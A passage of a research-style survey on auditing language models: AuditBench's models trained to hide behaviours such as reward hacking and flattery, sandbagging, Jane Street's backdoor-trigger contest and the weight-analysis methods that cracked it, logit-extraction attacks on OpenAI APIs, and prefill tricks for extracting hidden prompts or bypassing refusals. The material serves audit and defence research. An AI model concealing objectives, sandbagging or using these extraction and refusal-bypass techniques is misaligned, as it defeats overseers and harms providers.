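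Glitch tokens and tokenization can also identify a model from its text output, provided that the suspected model has a published tokenizer and reacts strongly enough for the effect to show in a few samples. These tests reveal which family a model belongs to, but they usually wouldn't detect a copy with rounded weights. Questions about rare knowledge can serve the same purpose. Zhang and Goldstein mention that people linked Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM by asking about ancient oracle bone inscriptions that few models could read. Ordinary questions work less well because unrelated models often give nearly identical answers to them.

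Failing one of these tests is more informative than passing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that a pass applies only to the prompts tested and does not certify that a service is honest. A host could also recognize a well-known test prompt and send only that request to the genuine model. Outsiders can make this harder by taking test prompts from their own everyday use.

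## Does deeper access find more when the right answer is known?

Zhang and Goldstein could measure how often a fingerprint fails because they knew the true origin of every model in their benchmark. People who search for anomalies rarely know the right answer in advance. Rumbelow and Watkins could count the strange tokens they found, but not the ones they missed. To measure what a search misses, researchers deliberately train a fault into a model and see who finds it and with which tools.

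In an *auditing game*, one group plants a fault in a model, and people who don't know what it is investigate. Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran one in 2025. They trained their model to conceal its objective of *reward hacking*, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores answers instead of doing the task well. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

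Three out of four is a good result for a concealed fault, but four teams are too few to show which tools or kinds of access helped. The same people can't play again, because they now know the answer. In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone was not enough to identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests.

### Fourteen hidden behaviours

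Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. Some versions learned the behaviour from 3,000 example conversations mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned it from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. The team then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. Combining the behaviours with the two ways of teaching them and the two ways of hiding them gave 56 models.

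The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated a target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model judged whether any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per target with each of 13 sets of tools, or 11,648 attempts in all. Ten guesses give it some chance of naming a common fault like flattery without any evidence, so the differences between tools are more informative than the success rates.

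| Tools added to ordinary chat | What the tools need | Attempts that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | Control of the prompt's format | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Control of the prompt's format | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Control of the prompt's format | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | Control of the prompt's format | 58.0% |
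| Steering towards honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the target model raw text to continue, without any chat format. User sampling gives it the marker that opens a user's turn, so it writes the user's message instead of an answer. These tools didn't help the agent on their own, partly because it often didn't use them, and it never tried text completion in two-thirds of the attempts where that tool was available. The versions with a helper worked much better because a second model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all on the target and gave the agent the results.

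Five of the tools read or changed activations. The logit lens returned early guesses at the next token. Two *steering* tools, which add a vector to the activations, as Vogel did with "cat", returned an altered answer alongside the normal one. A *sparse autoencoder* returned a list of recognizable features. An *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations, returned descriptions written in sentences.

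The lens and the autoencoder gave little benefit on any group of models, while the oracle and one of the two steering tools did best. The five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, left it at about 34% on models that had learned from demonstrations, and lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. Averaged over all 56 models, the tools barely changed the success rate. Much of this was due to steering towards honesty, which made models admit to faults they didn't have and led the agent to follow false leads. The other four tools did about 3 points better than chat alone, far behind the text tools with a helper.

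On the hardest models, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points. Each rate for this group comes from 224 attempts, so a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

Results for single behaviours were more mixed. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the user brought up specific legislation. In one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, 14 with the oracle, and 15 with either prefilling or text completion and a helper. No activation tool worked on the model that praised only Anthropic's researchers. With user sampling and a helper, however, that model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then tried claiming to work at different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version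 and 14 of 16 on another.

The three best tools (prefilling, text completion and user sampling) all need more than ordinary chat access, though none of them reads activations. Text completion and user sampling don't work through an API that wraps every message in its own chat format, and some APIs don't accept a prefill. Anyone who runs open weights can use all three. For an outsider with only a chat API, the 35.5% is the closest estimate.

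Someone with the weights can also use every text method, so they are able to find at least as much as someone with only text access, but they may find less if they have limited time and spend it on misleading clues. A stronger agent, or a person, might make better use of the activation tools than Claude Haiku 4.5 did.

### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street published four models with hidden triggers and invited the public to find the triggers. Three were altered versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each, and the fourth was a warm-up with about 7 billion. Entrants could download all the weights, but each large model took up about 600 gigabytes, so the firm also offered an API that returned answers and activations.

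| Model | Trigger | Response | Entrants who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | First 15 digits of π | The golden ratio, spelled out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A Game of Life board drawn with "O" and "." | The board's next state | 3 |
| Model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |
| Model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 |

*Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (Kruger, 2026) reports that about 100 people entered the challenge. The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells in which each cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours are alive.

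*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, describes a search that relied on the API. Given the system message "Current year: 2025.", model 1 wrote a login check that compared passwords in plain text, though it otherwise compared scrambled ones. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and neither did 2025 without the colon. This looked like a trigger, but "Hello." also produced the insecure code. For model 2, tushard's best candidate was a wrapper that made the model reply in the format of a software tool, but it also worked on model 1. Neither the year message nor the wrapper was a planted trigger.

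The warm-up model was small enough to run at home, and outsiders worked out that it was an altered version of the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. This allowed a method called *weight amplification*, which exaggerates the difference between the altered and the original weights:

$$W(\alpha) = W_{base} + \alpha\,(W_{altered} - W_{base})$$

The factor α multiplies the difference between the original and altered weights, so α = 1 gives the altered model. If the alteration moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.52, α = 5 moves it to 0.60. In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, saladino93 reports that the model began to recite the golden ratio without any trigger at an α of about 5, and produced gibberish at 10. This led saladino93 to try other mathematical constants, and a few prompts about π made the model recite the golden ratio at α = 1. Amplifying the weight change revealed the response,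 and prompts alone were then enough to find what triggered it.

Log-probabilities could also reveal the response. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes building texts token by token, using tokens that the altered model favoured much more than the original did. Several of the highest-scoring texts turned into the golden ratio. This method needs an API that returns log-probabilities for both models, but it doesn't need access to their weights.

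On model 1, saladino93 spent about a month on prompts and activations through the API and learned little more than that models 1 and 2 resembled each other more than model 3. On the last day he turned to the weights. He subtracted DeepSeek-V3's published weights from model 1's and broke the difference into separate directions:

$$\Delta W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The altered layer's output for an input vector $x$ differs from the original's by $\sum_k \sigma_k (v_k \cdot x)\,u_k$. If $\sigma_1$ is by far the largest, the alteration mostly affects inputs that point along $v_1$. In early layers, a token's vector is still close to its row in E_in, so the tokens whose rows point along $v_1$ are the ones the alteration affects most. In layers 3 to 5, many of these tokens contained "O" or ".O".

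He gave such tokens to Google's Gemini, which soon suggested grids. When he sent model 1 a bare grid of dots and Os, it counted each cell's neighbours and printed the next board. Model 2 only described the grid as diamond-shaped. Adding "Solve this:" above the grid stopped model 1 from responding to it, which helps explain why nobody would find the trigger by chatting.

Two other entrants made similar calculations and got the wrong answer. Kruger also saw "." and "O" among the top tokens, but dismissed them as noise and pursued "October". He tested whether each candidate made the model agree to write "I hate you" 100 times, and concluded that the trigger was the date October 2025. After Jane Street announced the results, he posted a correction saying that the model had only been following his system messages. He also reported that the calculation was one of three winning approaches. zxsimon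 found words about clean energy in model 1's later layers but did not find the Game of Life.

### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before any of these experiments, that outside auditors need more than black-box access. They start from the premise that nobody can test every possible input, so someone who sees only outputs has to guess which ones matter. Model 1 strongly supports this premise, because its trigger was a bare grid that no standard test would include. The premise is weaker for faults that appear in ordinary conversation, such as the flattery and self-promotion that the agent in *AuditBench* reliably found by chatting. An outsider also doesn't always have to guess the input, because user sampling gets the model to write it.

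They also argue that black-box results can mislead because they depend on which inputs the tester chose. The insecure login check is a good example. But Kruger and zxsimon were misled even though they had the full weights, and steering misled the agent in *AuditBench*. Deeper access gives a tester more evidence to use but also more to misread, so the risk of false leads isn't a reason to prefer it.

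Another premise is that weights allow stronger attacks. They let a tester calculate how replacing a token in the prompt would change the output, and so improve the prompt step by step. zxsimon tried this on the warm-up model with the golden ratio as the target. The search quickly found prompts containing "pi". On the large models, it found strings of mostly meaningless tokens that made each model repeat a particular word, such as "REF" for model 3. It could not find reliable prompts for these words on the original DeepSeek-V3, so the alterations probably made the words easier to trigger. But the search optimizes for whatever response the tester supplies, and zxsimon supplied the wrong one for model 1.

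Casper and colleagues also argue that internal evidence can help show that a fault is absent, which black-box tests can never do. For example, if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would have no basis for pandering to that user's politics. *AuditBench* and Jane Street's contest can't test this argument, because every model in them had a planted fault.

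A contest announced on Hugging Face's forum, *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, comes closer. Of its seven models, five are decoys, one demonstrates the mechanism, and one has a secret trigger sentence. The organisers say that every published scanner they could run on the model with the secret trigger missed it, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious. They built the fault and picked the scanners, so their claim needs independent testing.

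Casper and colleagues also expect information from outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results, to help auditors choose tests and trace causes. The contest supports this in one respect, because amplification and the subtraction of weights both require knowing which model the developer started from and having a copy of it. Background information can also mislead. Kruger read that one of the organisers was interested in a paper about models with date triggers, and this helped persuade him that model 1 had a date trigger.

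The results support the claim that black-box access is insufficient for some faults, but they don't show that deeper access is sufficient. Even with the weights, nobody found the triggers of models 2 and 3. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, partly because the same tests work whatever is inside the model. For example, the text tools in *AuditBench* would work on any model that accepts the prompts, while its autoencoder had to be one trained on Llama 3.3 70B's own activations.

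### Planted and natural faults

Planted faults are easier to find than natural ones in several ways. Entrants in a contest know there is something to find, and often have the original model for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training like theirs changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Some of their models were trained on thousands of documents describing their own fault. This probably explains why text completion with a helper, which prompts a model to write more such documents, succeeded on those models more than 80% of the time.

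In other ways, planted faults are harder to find than accidental ones. Jane Street chose its triggers to be hard to guess, whereas nobody trained GPT-3 to hide its trouble with " SolidGoldMagikarp" or designed the seahorse failure, which Vogel explained from activations, to be difficult to trigger. Even so, the π trigger became broader during training, and the warm-up model often responded to general mentions of "pi".

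Under an answer key, only the planted fault also counts as a discovery. Jane Street's list of common false leads included DeepSeek's models identifying themselves as Claude after the greeting "hello claude". That is a real anomaly, but the contest's organisers didn't plant it. The login check that becomes insecure after "Current year: 2025." may be another unplanted anomaly. Sending the same prompts to the original DeepSeek-V3 would show whether the behaviour came from Jane Street's training or was already there.

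## How and why has API access narrowed?

Jane Street's contest API returned activations as well as answers. Commercial APIs return much less, and several of the discoveries described above relied on features that companies have since withdrawn. For example, janus matched OpenAI's models by reading logprobs from base models, and Rager and colleagues found DeepSeek-R1's forbidden topics with a prefill.

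### OpenAI, from GPT-3 to GPT-6

In early 2023, OpenAI's API returned logprobs for the GPT-3 models, including the base models. Users could combine these with *echo*, a setting that repeats the prompt in the output, to get the probability of every token in a text they supplied. An outsider could have used this to measure, in a single request, how well a closed model had memorized a book passage. OpenAI stopped allowing the combination later that year, which Carlini and colleagues cite as an example of a security measure.

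At first, the newer chat models returned no logprobs. As a user pointed out in *Is logprobs being deprecated*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers could reach GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 only through the chat API, which didn't offer them. A reply in another thread, *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, quotes OpenAI as working on the last few gaps in the chat API, including logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2023) for one of its programming libraries lists the addition on 17 December 2023, nine months after GPT-4's release. Three days later, OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) showed developers how to request the five most likely tokens at each position.

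On 3 March 2024 OpenAI changed its API so that logit bias still affected which token the model produced but no longer affected the returned logprobs, as a user worked out in *Logit_bias does not work now*. In the four-token example about France, a bias of +6 on " banana" still makes the model answer " banana" about 70% of the time. But the API now lists " Paris" at −0.18 and " Lyon" at −2.18, as if there were no bias, so an outsider can't use the bias to get " banana" onto the list and read its logprob. At about the same time, the list grew from five tokens to 20, according to another user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*

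The placeholder value of −9999.0 blocks a workaround for this change. Without it, an outsider could use a large bias to make the model produce any token and then read that token's true logprob, one request at a time.

Access narrowed again with reasoning models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a forum user quotes the error that the original GPT-5 models return, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Log-probabilities came back with GPT-5.1, apparently without an announcement, for requests that set the *reasoning effort* to "none", which makes the model answer without reasoning first.

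Logprobs came back only partially. Another user in the thread tested four models, and all four returned a logprob for the token they produced. GPT-5.1 also listed up to five likely tokens, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error for any list longer than one. Later, a request for 20 tokens worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini. These failures were probably bugs, because they gave only a generic error message, and the API has specific messages for requests that OpenAI doesn't allow. A bug that lasts for weeks still prevents outsiders from running experiments that need the missing data.

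OpenAI's next generation of models also restricts logprobs by reasoning effort. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests must leave out temperature, top_p and logprobs unless the reasoning effort is "none". Some of the models don't accept "none", so they never return logprobs. The release dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026).

| Model | Released in 2026 | Accepts "none" | Logprobs |
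|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | Never |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | Yes | With "none" |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | With "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | Never |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | With "none" |

GPT-6 Sol accepted "none", but its successor, released a week later, did not. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and their changelog entry doesn't mention logprobs.

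Losing control of *top_p*, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability, can also hide rare tokens. The user who quoted the GPT-5 error also claimed that OpenAI had fixed top_p at 0.98 for earlier GPT-5 models. In the France example, " Paris", " Lyon" and " the" together have a probability of 0.994, so a top_p of 0.98 excludes " banana". An outsider would normally see " banana" about once in 177 answers, but with this limit they would never see it. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure. If it is right, sampling can't fully replace logprobs for rare tokens on those models.

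### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's API never offered a logit bias, as Carlini and colleagues note in a blog post about their attack. It did accept a prefill, which Rager and colleagues used to search Claude Haiku 3.5 for forbidden topics.

According to Anthropic's guide for developers switching to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was the first Opus model to reject prefills. From Opus 4.7 on, the API also returns an error if a developer sets temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the draw to the k most likely tokens) to anything but the default. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 have the same restrictions. Outsiders can therefore no longer set the temperature to 0 to get these models' most likely answer, or raise it to bring out unlikely ones.

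Anthropic also changed what developers see of a model's reasoning. Opus 4.6 returned a summary by default, but since Opus 4.7 the reasoning field has been empty unless the developer asks for the summary. When CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, it could read the reasoning and found cases where the model planned the requested code and then refused to write it. A summary might leave out such a plan, so an outsider couldn't reliably compare Opus 5's reasoning with its answers.

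Opus 4.7 also has a new tokenizer, which can produce up to 35% more tokens for the same text. Anthropic's token-counting service lets outsiders detect a change of tokenizer, but a count doesn't show where the tokenizer splits the text.

Less is documented about Google. Carlini and colleagues report that Google changed its API shortly before OpenAI did, to limit requests that combine a logit bias with logprobs. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a post on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin described an error when requesting logprobs from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The reply was that Gemini did "not yet" support them through the interface that copies OpenAI's format. This doesn't show that Google had withdrawn anything, since other interfaces to Gemini may offer logprobs.

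### How logprobs exposed part of a model

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in early 2024 in response to a method for extracting a model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues had thought of the method in 2020, but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its API after the customary 90 days, OpenAI followed on 3 March, and the team then published its paper. Most of the team worked at Google DeepMind and one member worked at OpenAI, so they weren't outsiders to every model they discussed.

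The attack exploits the shape of the unembedding matrix. Let $h$ be the last internal vector, with $d$ entries. The logits for a prompt are $z = Wh$, where $W$ has one row per token and $d$ columns. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while $d$ is usually a few thousand, so a few thousand numbers determine all 100,000 logits. If an outsider collects the logits for many prompts and puts them side by side as the columns of a table $Q$, then

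$$Q = WH \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le d$$

where the columns of $H$ are the internal vectors for those prompts. The *rank* is the number of columns that remain after removing every column that is a mixture of the others.

Suppose the model in the France example has $d = 2$, so each token has a row of two numbers. The prompt "The capital of France is" has the internal vector (2, 1), and two other prompts have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 0).

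| Token | Row of W | Logit, prompt A: (2, 1) | Logit, prompt B: (1, 2) | Logit, prompt C: (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | (1, 2) | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| " Lyon" | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| " the" | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| " banana" | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1 | −3 |

For every token, the logit for prompt C is twice the logit for prompt A minus the logit for prompt B. For " Paris", for example, 2 × 4 − 5 = 3. The logits for any further prompt are also a mixture of those for A and B, because any vector of two numbers is a mixture of (2, 1) and (1, 2). An outsider can therefore tell from the logits alone that $d$ is 2.

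Rounding makes the relation inexact in a real model, so researchers calculate the table's *singular values*, which measure how much each independent direction contributes and drop sharply once the directions run out. Carlini and colleagues tested this on six open-weight models whose size they knew and found $d$ to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 because the model uses only 757 of its 768 dimensions.

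### Reading tokens that aren't on the list

The attack needs logits for thousands of tokens per prompt, and the APIs returned logprobs for only five. The logit bias filled the gap. A bias of $b$ multiplies a token's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^b$. If $p_b$ is the token's probability with the bias, solving for the original probability gives

$$p = \frac{p_b}{e^{b}\,(1 - p_b) + p_b}$$

With a bias of +6, " banana" has a probability of 0.696. Since $e^6$ is about 403, the probability without the bias is 0.696 / (403 × 0.304 + 0.696), or about 0.0056.

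Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) generalize this formula to several tokens at once in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, but point out that it fails in practice. A bias large enough to bring any token onto the list pushes $p_b$ so close to 1 that the computer rounds $1 - p_b$ to zero, and the formula then returns a probability of 1 for every token. Both teams instead compared each biased token with the token that was already the most likely, as in the first " banana" example. The most likely token takes one of the five places on the list, so each request measures four new tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 requests per prompt.

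Carlini and colleagues reduced this further by using a strong bias to make the model write the same token repeatedly. Each repetition counted as a new prompt, and the API returned a list of logprobs for each one, so a single request supplied data for many prompts.

Shortening the list to one token and limiting the bias to a small penalty would not have stopped the attack. Suppose an API reports a logprob only for the most likely token and allows only a bias of −1. Applying that bias to " the" raises the probability of " Paris" from 0.839 to 0.862, because lowering one token leaves more probability for the rest. An outsider can calculate from this increase that " the" had a probability of 0.042. The method needs one request per token, and in the team's tests it was much less precise than reading logprobs from a list of five.

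### What the attacks recovered

OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to attack five of its models, and later confirmed every size they recovered. It asked them not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models.

| Model | Recovered d | Cost of finding d | Cost of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
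| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team extracted the full matrix only for ada and babbage, and then deleted all the data. The attack cannot recover $W$ exactly, because multiplying $W$ by any invertible $d \times d$ matrix $G$ and the internal vectors by its inverse leaves every logit unchanged. It therefore gives $WG$ for some unknown $G$.

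Finlayson and two colleagues at the University of Southern California worked on the same problem independently. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full sets of probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They guessed that the embedding size $d$ was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and about 500 corrupted outputs would explain the difference. They suggested that the model had around 7 billion active parameters, since most known models with that $d$ do.

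The measurement is much better evidence than the guess of 4,096. Errors can only add directions, so $d$ is very likely no more than about 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues chose 4,096 because it is a power of two, but OpenAI confirmed a size of 1,536 for babbage-002, so its models don't always follow that convention. The parameter count depends on the guess and on a second convention about how wide models of a given size are. Finlayson and colleagues also note that a mixture-of-experts model could have many more parameters than are active at once.

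Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider could also mislead anyone who measures $d$ by adding columns to $W$ and feeding them random noise, which barely affects the output. They made the smallest GPT-2 look as if it had 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

### What outsiders lost with the leak

The attack's main output, a full set of logits, would also have helped outsiders check which model they were using. In the four-token example, the logit of " the" equals a quarter of the logit of " Paris", plus a quarter of that of " Lyon", plus half of that of " banana". For prompt A this is 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. The relation holds for every prompt, and also for logprobs, because the softmax subtracts the same amount from every logit.

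Relations like this act as a fingerprint for the model. If a company changes its hidden instructions, $h$ and the logprobs change, but the relation still holds because $W$ is the same. If the company retrains the whole model, $W$ changes and the relation no longer holds. Finlayson and colleagues call the set of all outputs that a given $W$ allows the model's *image*. They tested the idea on Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. An output from the copy saved at step 120,000 fitted that copy's image but not the images of the copies saved just before and after it.

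The image could have helped Chauvin and colleagues work out what kind of change their logprob tracking had detected, such as new instructions or full retraining. Finlayson and colleagues think LoRA updates may also be recognizable, but they left the method for future work. They acknowledge that a company could disguise a borrowed model by retraining it slightly to change the image.

The relation between the four tokens also means that this model would never write " the" at temperature 0. The logit of " the" is a weighted average of the other three logits, so it can't be higher than all of them, and " the" can never be the likeliest token, whatever the prompt. Finlayson and colleagues point out that outsiders could find such tokens in a closed model from its image alone. The earlier research they cite found these tokens to be rare in real models.

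### Would the recovered matrix have shown under-trained tokens?

Neither paper looked for glitch tokens, but the recovered matrix could have helped find them. ada and babbage are base GPT-3 models with GPT-2's vocabulary, so each has a row for " SolidGoldMagikarp" in its output matrix.

Land and Bartolo's tests don't carry over directly. One uses the length of a token's row in E_in, but the attack recovers only E_out. The other uses the cosine distance from the average unused row, which depends on angles, and the unknown $G$ distorts angles. In the earlier example of a tied model, the average unused row was (−0.8, −0.6), and " quokka", a rare but trained token, had the row (0.3, −0.4), at a cosine distance of 1.00. If $G$ divides the first column by ten, the rows become (−0.08, −0.6) and (0.03, −0.4), and the distance falls to 0.02, which would make " quokka" look unused.

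Differences between rows survive better. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are two rows of $W$, the corresponding recovered rows differ by

$$\tilde w_i - \tilde w_j = (w_i - w_j)\,G$$

so identical rows stay identical, and nearly identical rows stay close together unless $G$ stretches the small difference between them. The outsider can also cancel $G$ by measuring every difference relative to how much the recovered rows vary in that direction:

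$$D_{ij}^2 = (\tilde w_i - \tilde w_j)\,\tilde C^{-1}\,(\tilde w_i - \tilde w_j)^{\top}$$

Here $\tilde C$ is the covariance matrix of the recovered rows, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The result is the same for every possible $G$, so it equals the value the company would calculate from the real $W$. Working with differences also removes the constant that separates logprobs from logits.

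Unused tokens would therefore show up as a tight cluster if their rows in $W$ were close together. Land and Bartolo explained that training pushes all unused output rows in the same direction, but each row starts from different random values. If the push was weak and OpenAI used little weight decay, the rows could be far apart. Noise in the recovery would probably not have hidden a cluster, because the error was less than 0.0007 per entry, compared with a difference of about 0.02 between the weights of a trained model and random ones.

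An outsider wouldn't need the matrix, because two tokens with nearly identical rows get nearly identical logits for every prompt and would stand out after a few dozen prompts. With GPT-2's vocabulary and four tokens per request, getting the logits for 30 prompts takes about 377,000 requests. Asking the model to repeat every token takes about 50,000, and Rumbelow and Watkins had already done this on a GPT-3 model. The logits would have added evidence about why the tokens failed, since a model can fail to repeat a token that it saw often in training.

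They would not have solved the puzzle of " newcom", because that needed GPT-3's E_in, which was apparently separate from E_out.

### How complete was the fix?

Carlini and colleagues had suggested several remedies, including removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, adding noise to the logits, and refusing requests that use both a bias and logprobs. OpenAI's choice was mild, since developers could still use a logit bias to ban or favour tokens and could read more logprobs than before.

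The attack is still possible wherever an API offers a logit bias, because an outsider can search for the smallest bias that makes the model output a given token, as Morris and colleagues showed in 2023. This takes more requests: Carlini and colleagues needed a quarter of a request per logit with logprobs, while their best method without them needed 3.7. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimated that collecting the image would cost $512 with logprobs and about $16,000 with a plain search. They also noted that only one person has to do it. Once the image is public, anyone can compute all 100,000 probabilities from a few thousand of them, at least until the company changes $W$.

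Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that an API that lets users set a logit bias can leak the actual values of logits, even if it returns only tokens. Earlier attacks recovered only the differences between logits, because adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the output. Chen and Gong's attack relies on rounding. In the common 32-bit format, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two, so numbers just above 4 are twice as far apart as numbers just below it. When an outsider raises the bias on two tokens with almost equal logits, rounding can erase the difference between them once the sums pass 4, which can change the token the model chooses. The bias at which this happens shows how far the logits were from 4.

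Under the paper's assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 requests recover the exact logits of a pair of tokens. Once the differences between logits are known, that pair determines all the others. The team tested the method on 11 public models. In a separate experiment, it recovered a small model's whole output matrix, up to the unknown $G$, from tokens alone. The team didn't test a commercial API, and a provider can prevent the new leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias. But the results confirm that withholding logprobs doesn't hide the last layer as long as users can set a logit bias. OpenAI still described the logit bias setting on a help page in July 2026, though not every model has to support it.

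### What the companies said, and what they didn't

There is direct evidence only for a security motive, and only for the change to logit bias. OpenAI and Google made that change after researchers warned them privately, and the same researchers described the fix in public. It is less clear whether the threat justified the change. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer and thought the attack probably couldn't reach earlier layers, but they worried that later attacks might recover more. Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies should keep the leak open, because customers could use it to check for unannounced updates and knowing a model's $d$ wouldn't help a competitor build a better one.

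Carlini and colleagues' attack doesn't explain why reasoning models return no logprobs. The March 2024 fix had already stopped the logit bias from affecting the returned logprobs, so OpenAI could have returned the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-5's answers without reopening the cheap version of the attack. The error message for GPT-5 and the rule for GPT-6 both tie the restriction to reasoning without giving a reason for it.

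Part of the explanation may be that logprobs mean less for a model that reasons first. The probability that such a model gives answer $a$ is an average over all the chains of thought $c$ it might write:

$$P(a) = \sum_c P(c)\,P(a \mid c)$$

A logprob for the final answer measures only $P(a \mid c)$, the probability of the answer $a$ given the one chain of thought $c$ that the model wrote. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to " Paris" 60% of the time and to " Lyon" 40% of the time, and the model then writes whichever answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. Every request returns a confident answer, and no single logprob reveals the 60/40 split, so a developer who used the logprob as a measure of confidence would be misled. With the effort set to "none", there is no chain of thought and the problem disappears, which fits OpenAI's rule well.

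This is an inference, and it explains only why logprobs would be less useful. OpenAI could have returned them with a warning. Outsiders could still learn something by comparing logprobs before and after a small change to a prompt, although they would have to average over many chains of thought.

Companies may also want to stop rivals from copying their models. A rival can train its own model on another's output, and the model learns more per token from a full set of probabilities than from text. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason APIs never returned full sets. It could also explain why Anthropic returns at most a summary of the reasoning, since the full reasoning would be valuable training material. But Anthropic gives no reason in its guide, and a rival can still train on the answers. This motive would explain OpenAI's pattern as well as the design of reasoning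 models does, because the models without logprobs, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, are the strongest in the family and so the ones a rival would most want to copy.

The most likely motive for ending prefills is to prevent misuse. A user who writes the first words of a harmful answer can get a model to continue it when the model would otherwise have refused. Anthropic doesn't mention misuse, but it recommends other ways to control the format of an answer, which was one of the main legitimate uses of prefills. The guide's only comments on temperature are that prompting is a better way to steer the model and that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical answers.

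Protecting hidden instructions is a less likely reason for the narrowing. Morris and colleagues showed in November 2023 that next-token probabilities can reveal a hidden prompt, and OpenAI added logprobs to its chat API a month later. If the company had been very worried about revealing prompts, it would probably have waited. The March 2024 change made the method more expensive, since it needs nearly all the next-token probabilities, but that may have been a side effect.

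When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-3 models, citing business reasons, outsiders also lost access to logprobs from the original base models. This could happen without anyone deciding to restrict what outsiders could see.

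## What can outsiders still find through text alone?

Outsiders who have lost access to logprobs and prefills can still find anomalies just by reading a model's answers. For example, in November 2025 Richard Weiss noticed that the closed model Claude Opus 4.5 could recite a document of about 14,000 tokens that Anthropic had not published.

### The document inside Claude Opus 4.5

On 24 November, the day Anthropic released the model, Weiss was trying to get it to reveal its system message, the company's hidden instructions. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes his account. Weiss was used to recent Claude models inventing sections of their system message, but a section called "soul_overview" came up in several answers and was oddly specific. He regenerated one answer ten times, and the only difference he saw was a missing parenthetical remark. The text described Anthropic's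 mission and the values it wanted Claude to have. Weiss concluded that Anthropic had used it to train the model's personality and was not adding it to each conversation.

To recover the whole text, Weiss switched from the chat app, where the answers varied too much, to the API. He used a prefill, which Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended at the time. He gave the model the start of the document as the start of its own answer, requested many continuations in parallel, and kept the text on which they agreed.

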